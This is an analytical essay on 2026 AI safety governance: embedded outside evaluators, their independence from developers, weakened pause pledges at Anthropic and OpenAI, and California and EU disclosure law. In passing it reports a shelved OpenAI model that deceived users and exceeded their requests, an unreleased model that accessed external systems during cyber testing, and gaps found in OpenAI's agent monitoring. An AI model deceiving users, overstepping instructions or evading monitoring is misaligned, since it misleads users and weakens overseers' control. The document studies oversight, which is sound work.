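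OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time". It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI's reply would be more convincing with dates, because without them the company could describe any shortfall as a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI do intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and deeper access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. If the new terms let evaluators speak freely to staff and see most of what a safety researcher sees, the shortfall will have been a delay. If the terms stay the same, OpenAI will have replaced its September pledge with a weaker one.

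OpenAI's response is substantive for now, because evaluators are getting time, data and unreleased models, but it falls short of what Altman promised. Anthropic came closer to meeting its own pledge, although with only one evaluator so far and with heavy redactions.

### Access that existed before the pledges

Some of this access was not new. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR study their most capable internal models in the spring of 2026 and had given it private information about how they used those models. In March, METR published the results of a three-week test that one of its staff ran on Anthropic's internal monitoring. Before its pledge, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had begun a longer pilot with METR on risks such as loss of control.

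To measure what the pledges changed, a researcher should count only what was added after September. At Anthropic, the additions include access and workspace for six METR staff. At OpenAI, they include on-site teams from Apollo and Transluce. Some of the METR work might have happened without the pledges.

### Who the evaluators depend on

An outside evaluator can depend on a developer for money, other business or future access. In Gujarat, a system in which industrial plants neither chose nor paid their pollution auditors made the auditors more honest, but no AI developer has adopted the whole system.

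Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it checks evaluators' independence and never makes payment conditional on their conclusions. This removes the most direct financial pressure, but an evaluator may still worry about getting the next contract. According to an account of Google's process in the previous index, Future of Life Institute (2025), evaluators handed over their analyses and raw data, and Google's own experts rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. Even a completely independent evaluator has little influence on what the public reads under this arrangement.

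Accenture has closer ties to the company it will assess. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for the work and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. If Accenture's evaluators found Anthropic's newest model unsafe, they could create trouble for a product their own colleagues rely on.

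Anthropic has said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a large consultancy with many other clients, so it may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but its heavy use of Claude Code makes operational independence harder to achieve. Anthropic also acknowledged that funding from a shared pool or a government would be better, and said it was paying directly because neither source existed. Disclosing this conflict of interest lets readers take it into account but does not remove it. METR could provide a partial check by repeating a random sample of Accenture's tests.

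METR has less financial reason to please developers. OpenAI says it has no financial ties to METR, and METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But METR still needs developers' permission to see their internal systems. Working with several developers helps, because losing access to one would not end its work.

OpenAI's other evaluators differ in how independent they are. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff it sends. Transluce will also publish which requests for more access OpenAI granted or refused. A developer could report this information for all its evaluators, which would be more informative than a list of their names.

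Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But an evaluator that works mainly for the company's researchers gives the public little extra assurance, even if its work makes the models safer.

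A company's list of testers may not reveal its financial ties to them. In a survey, the institute asked Meta about testers with no financial or governance ties to the company. Meta's list included Scale AI, in which it had bought a 49 percent stake in 2025.

From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed their safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay for the audit but can't make payment depend on the result. It must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer will still choose its auditor.

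### What evaluators' reports have changed

Access helps the public only if someone acts on what evaluators find. The clearest results so far are corrections to companies' arguments. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report that put the risk of catastrophe from automated research at "very low". METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but not with Anthropic's argument for it. It found that a staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

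METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators used non-public material that Anthropic had given them for this review. They also used what they had seen for their previous review of an Anthropic report, including five passages missing from that report's public version and answers to more than two dozen questions about it. A reader who had seen only the published February report could have criticised the survey's size, but would probably have found it harder to spot the miscounted answer.

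Correcting a report is a smaller change than altering how a company develops or uses its models. METR also recommended that Anthropic survey more staff and give them more detailed answer choices. Anthropic published another risk report in August, and METR reviewed the same section in November, so a researcher can compare the two surveys to see whether Anthropic followed the advice.

In one case, outside access may have led a company to change its operations. In October 2026, METR reported that two outside researchers had found several new weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. In the same month as METR's report, OpenAI said that it now monitors every such run for its most capable models. The timing suggests that the researchers contributed to this change,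 but OpenAI may already have planned it.

Reports can also change what the public and legislators demand. METR's November report on Anthropic raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people in the field called for new regulation, according to NPR. That same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal law. Unlike a voluntary pledge, such a law could stop a developer from withdrawing access after an unwelcome report.

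Researchers could measure these effects more systematically by listing each recommendation in a public report, the company's reply, and any change the evaluator later confirmed. METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's tests for its gpt-oss models came close, since it included both METR's recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. Suppose one company's evaluators make 20 recommendations, the company accepts 15, and the evaluators later confirm 12 changes. Another company gives its evaluators wider access, and they make 40 recommendations but confirm only 4 changes. The first company has done more with its evaluators' findings, even though the second has been more open.

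## Safety rules that would delay a release

Outside evaluators can recommend that a developer hold a model back, but the developer decides whether to release it. Most leading developers have published rules for that decision in their safety frameworks. A safety rule is binding if it makes the company give up something it wants, such as a launch or a training run.

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous abilities. Its first three models score 20, 30 and 45, and it releases them all. The company has kept its promise, but it would have released the same models without one. If the fourth model scores 60, a company that meant its promise will hold the model back, while one that did not will release it anyway, rewrite the rule or find a reason to doubt the test. Until a model scores above 50, both companies have the same record, so nobody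 can tell from their conduct whether the rule is symbolic or substantive.

Cases where a safety rule would delay a release are rare, partly because the developer usually sets the threshold, runs the test and can edit the rule. Developers also try to have safeguards ready before they need them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) says that withdrawing a model or deleting its weights "should rarely be necessary" because the company expects to have temporary protections available.

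A safety rule can change a company's conduct without delaying a release. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards (ASL-3) to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without a policy of this kind (Karnofsky, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). His view carries some weight because he was arguing for a looser policy. But Anthropic says it could put these safeguards in place at reasonable cost, so this case doesn't show what it would do if it could comply only by stopping.

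### Anthropic's promise to pause

Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training if a new model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security before the company had met that standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could instead approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. In a footnote, Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

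In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how this exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened it in 2024, in the second version of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company said it could not commit to following alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) contains two promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The table compares the old and new rules for a company that lacks the safeguards it needs.

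| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay as needed while the lead lasts |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| At least one close competitor lacks strong safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the exception | No promise to delay |

The last row matters most, because Karnofsky thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity. Anthropic also states in version 3.1 that it may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. It has not promised to pause in those circumstances, so it would not break a commitment by continuing.

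### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower studies had not shown that the risk was high. The American government had moved slowly on safety. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The policy's own central argument is that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

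Karnofsky adds that the old rule distorted the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds would have required a pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But if a strict rule gives a company a strong reason to overlook that it applies, the absence of a trigger is even weaker evidence of safety.

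The change has three main possible explanations. Anthropic may have corrected a badly designed rule. It may have dropped a promise once it saw what it would have to give up to keep it, as companies in other industries have done before a deadline. Or it may never have been willing to pause.

The timing gives some support to the second explanation. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026), the company decided on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold. However, crossing the old threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks, but not a pause.

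Karnofsky had also been pushing for a new policy for about a year, so the rewrite was not a sudden reaction to Opus 4.6. But he reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing higher thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to meet the requirements for those thresholds in time without a pause or something close to one. The company could therefore foresee that keeping the requirements might delay its releases.

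Karnofsky also supports the third explanation, writing that he does not believe any leading developer would pause alone for long because of such a policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes an Anthropic employee who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". One of the critics he quotes says other employees had said much the same in private. Mowshowitz thinks the company broke promises people had relied on, but he credits it with admitting the change in advance.

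Dated drafts and board minutes could show how much weight the directors gave to safety, competition and lost revenue. Without them, the safest conclusion is that the old policy's rules about safeguards changed the company's operations, while its promise to pause had no effect on a release that outsiders can identify. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports. They came to prefer an honest revision to a promise the company would not keep.

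OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their pause pledges. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute criticised the weakened pledges of all three companies and Anthropic. Some of the four cited their competitors' conduct.

The four companies may have faced the same competition, or some may have copied Anthropic, as Williams and Freund feared. Their lawyers may also have wanted fewer firm promises once California began to enforce published frameworks in January 2026. Dated copies of each framework would help separate these explanations, because edits made before February 2026 can't be imitations of Anthropic's rewrite. The institute made its finding before OpenAI and Anthropic withheld something later in 2026.

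### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

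OpenAI gave up a planned launch, which is better evidence of a substantive response than a policy it has never had to apply. But it may have done so for reasons other than safety.

| Explanation | Evidence so far | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A safety rule stopped the release | OpenAI cited its safety tests | The model's scores, and a pass mark set before the tests |
| The model was a poor product | Customers may not want an assistant that deceives them | Advice from product managers before the decision |
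| The delay cost little | OpenAI had other new models to sell | Sales forecasts, and the date when work on GPT-6.2 Astra began |
| OpenAI wanted good publicity | It confirmed the decision only after a newspaper reported it | Internal messages about how to announce the decision |

Publicity is the weakest of these explanations, because a company that wanted credit would probably have announced the decision itself. The explanation that OpenAI had little to lose is harder to dismiss. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other GPT-6 models only the week before. But the cancelled model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, so the company did give something up.

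The release of GPT-6.2 Astra does not undo the earlier decision. If the new model did better on the same tests with the same pass mark, OpenAI used the extra time to fix the problem. If OpenAI lowered the pass mark or trained the model to recognise the tests, it only postponed the risk. It also matters whether employees kept using GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that oversteps its instructions can do damage inside a company too.

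A month before it cancelled the model, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also began to rewrite its safety framework. To judge this episode, a researcher would need to compare the old and new frameworks and check when the run resumed. If the old rules would have required a longer pause, the rewrite allowed OpenAI to resume the run sooner.

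### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay would last six weeks, or longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training. This difference matters because a company that delays only the release can keep improving the model and using it for its own research. Records of chip use would show whether training had stopped, and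 METR's evaluators inside the company might be able to check them.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. This suggests that investors expected the delay to do little harm, but it doesn't measure what the company gave up. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a week from its current models and would earn $1.1 billion with the new one. A six-week delay costs it the extra $100 million a week, or $600 million in total, and more if customers leave for a competitor. Its shares could still rise if investors thought the delay made a lawsuit or a costly accident less likely.

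The delay came as people in AI safety who had once been close to Anthropic were growing more critical of the company, so the delay may have been a response to pressure. Anthropic may also have needed the time to finish the product. A list of safety problems written before the announcement, with a record of when staff fixed each one, would help separate these explanations.

It is also unclear whether a rule required the delay. Anthropic's policy page (2026), updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, as current. That version contains the same two promises to delay as version 3.1. If the company had recorded that one of the conditions for those promises applied, the delay would be evidence of a binding rule. Otherwise, it was a voluntary decision, which could be just as costly, but outsiders can infer less from it about the next model.

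Anthropic might yet turn the decision into a rule. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company planned to produce a policy on the pace of development by January 15, four days after the six weeks end. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit that he was wrong about Anthropic if it paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks would test his view only weakly compared with a longer delay during which competitors released better models.

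### Records the law requires

Since 2026, some of the disclosure that outsiders rely on has been required by law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice.

| Record | Who receives it | What the public can see |
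|---|---|---|
| Safety framework under SB 53 | The public | The text, except for redactions to protect matters such as trade secrets and security |
| Report on a new model under SB 53 | The public | A summary of the risk assessment and of any role outside evaluators played |
| Serious safety incidents under SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days | Anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 |
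| Risks from internal use under SB 53 | The same office, normally every three months | Usually nothing |
| Framework and model reports under the EU code | The European Commission's AI Office | Summaries in some cases |
| Serious incidents under the AI Act | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Usually nothing |

The confidential records would be the most useful for judging whether a rule was binding. A regulator could compare a model's test results with the company's threshold and see whether staff had used the model before the tests were complete. The public would normally see only the company's summary.

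SB 53 does not set a danger threshold at which a developer must stop. A company may also weaken its framework, but it must publish and explain any material change within 30 days, which makes revisions easier to track. Under the EU code, companies agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they define the criteria themselves.

Developers can also keep their legal duties separate from their broader promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. The company says there that its voluntary Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A researcher who finds that a company broke a promise in one of these documents therefore needs to check whether the law covers that document.

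### Alleged breaches

An early accusation under SB 53 depended on the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. It said OpenAI had not put these in place.

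OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. The explanation is plausible if documents from before the release contain the same interpretation. If the interpretation first appeared with the model, OpenAI may have narrowed the rule when it became inconvenient.

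Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for OpenAI. No ruling on the complaint is publicly known. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so its penalties could matter much more to a large company.

Companies sometimes report their own breaches. In October 2024, Anthropic said that it had completed safety tests three days late and had not fully followed its policy in three other ways. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the extra time would prevent rushed work. The admission shows that someone at the company was checking compliance, but missing a deadline by three days did the company little harm. An admission that it should have held back a profitable model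 would be much stronger evidence that it takes its rules seriously.
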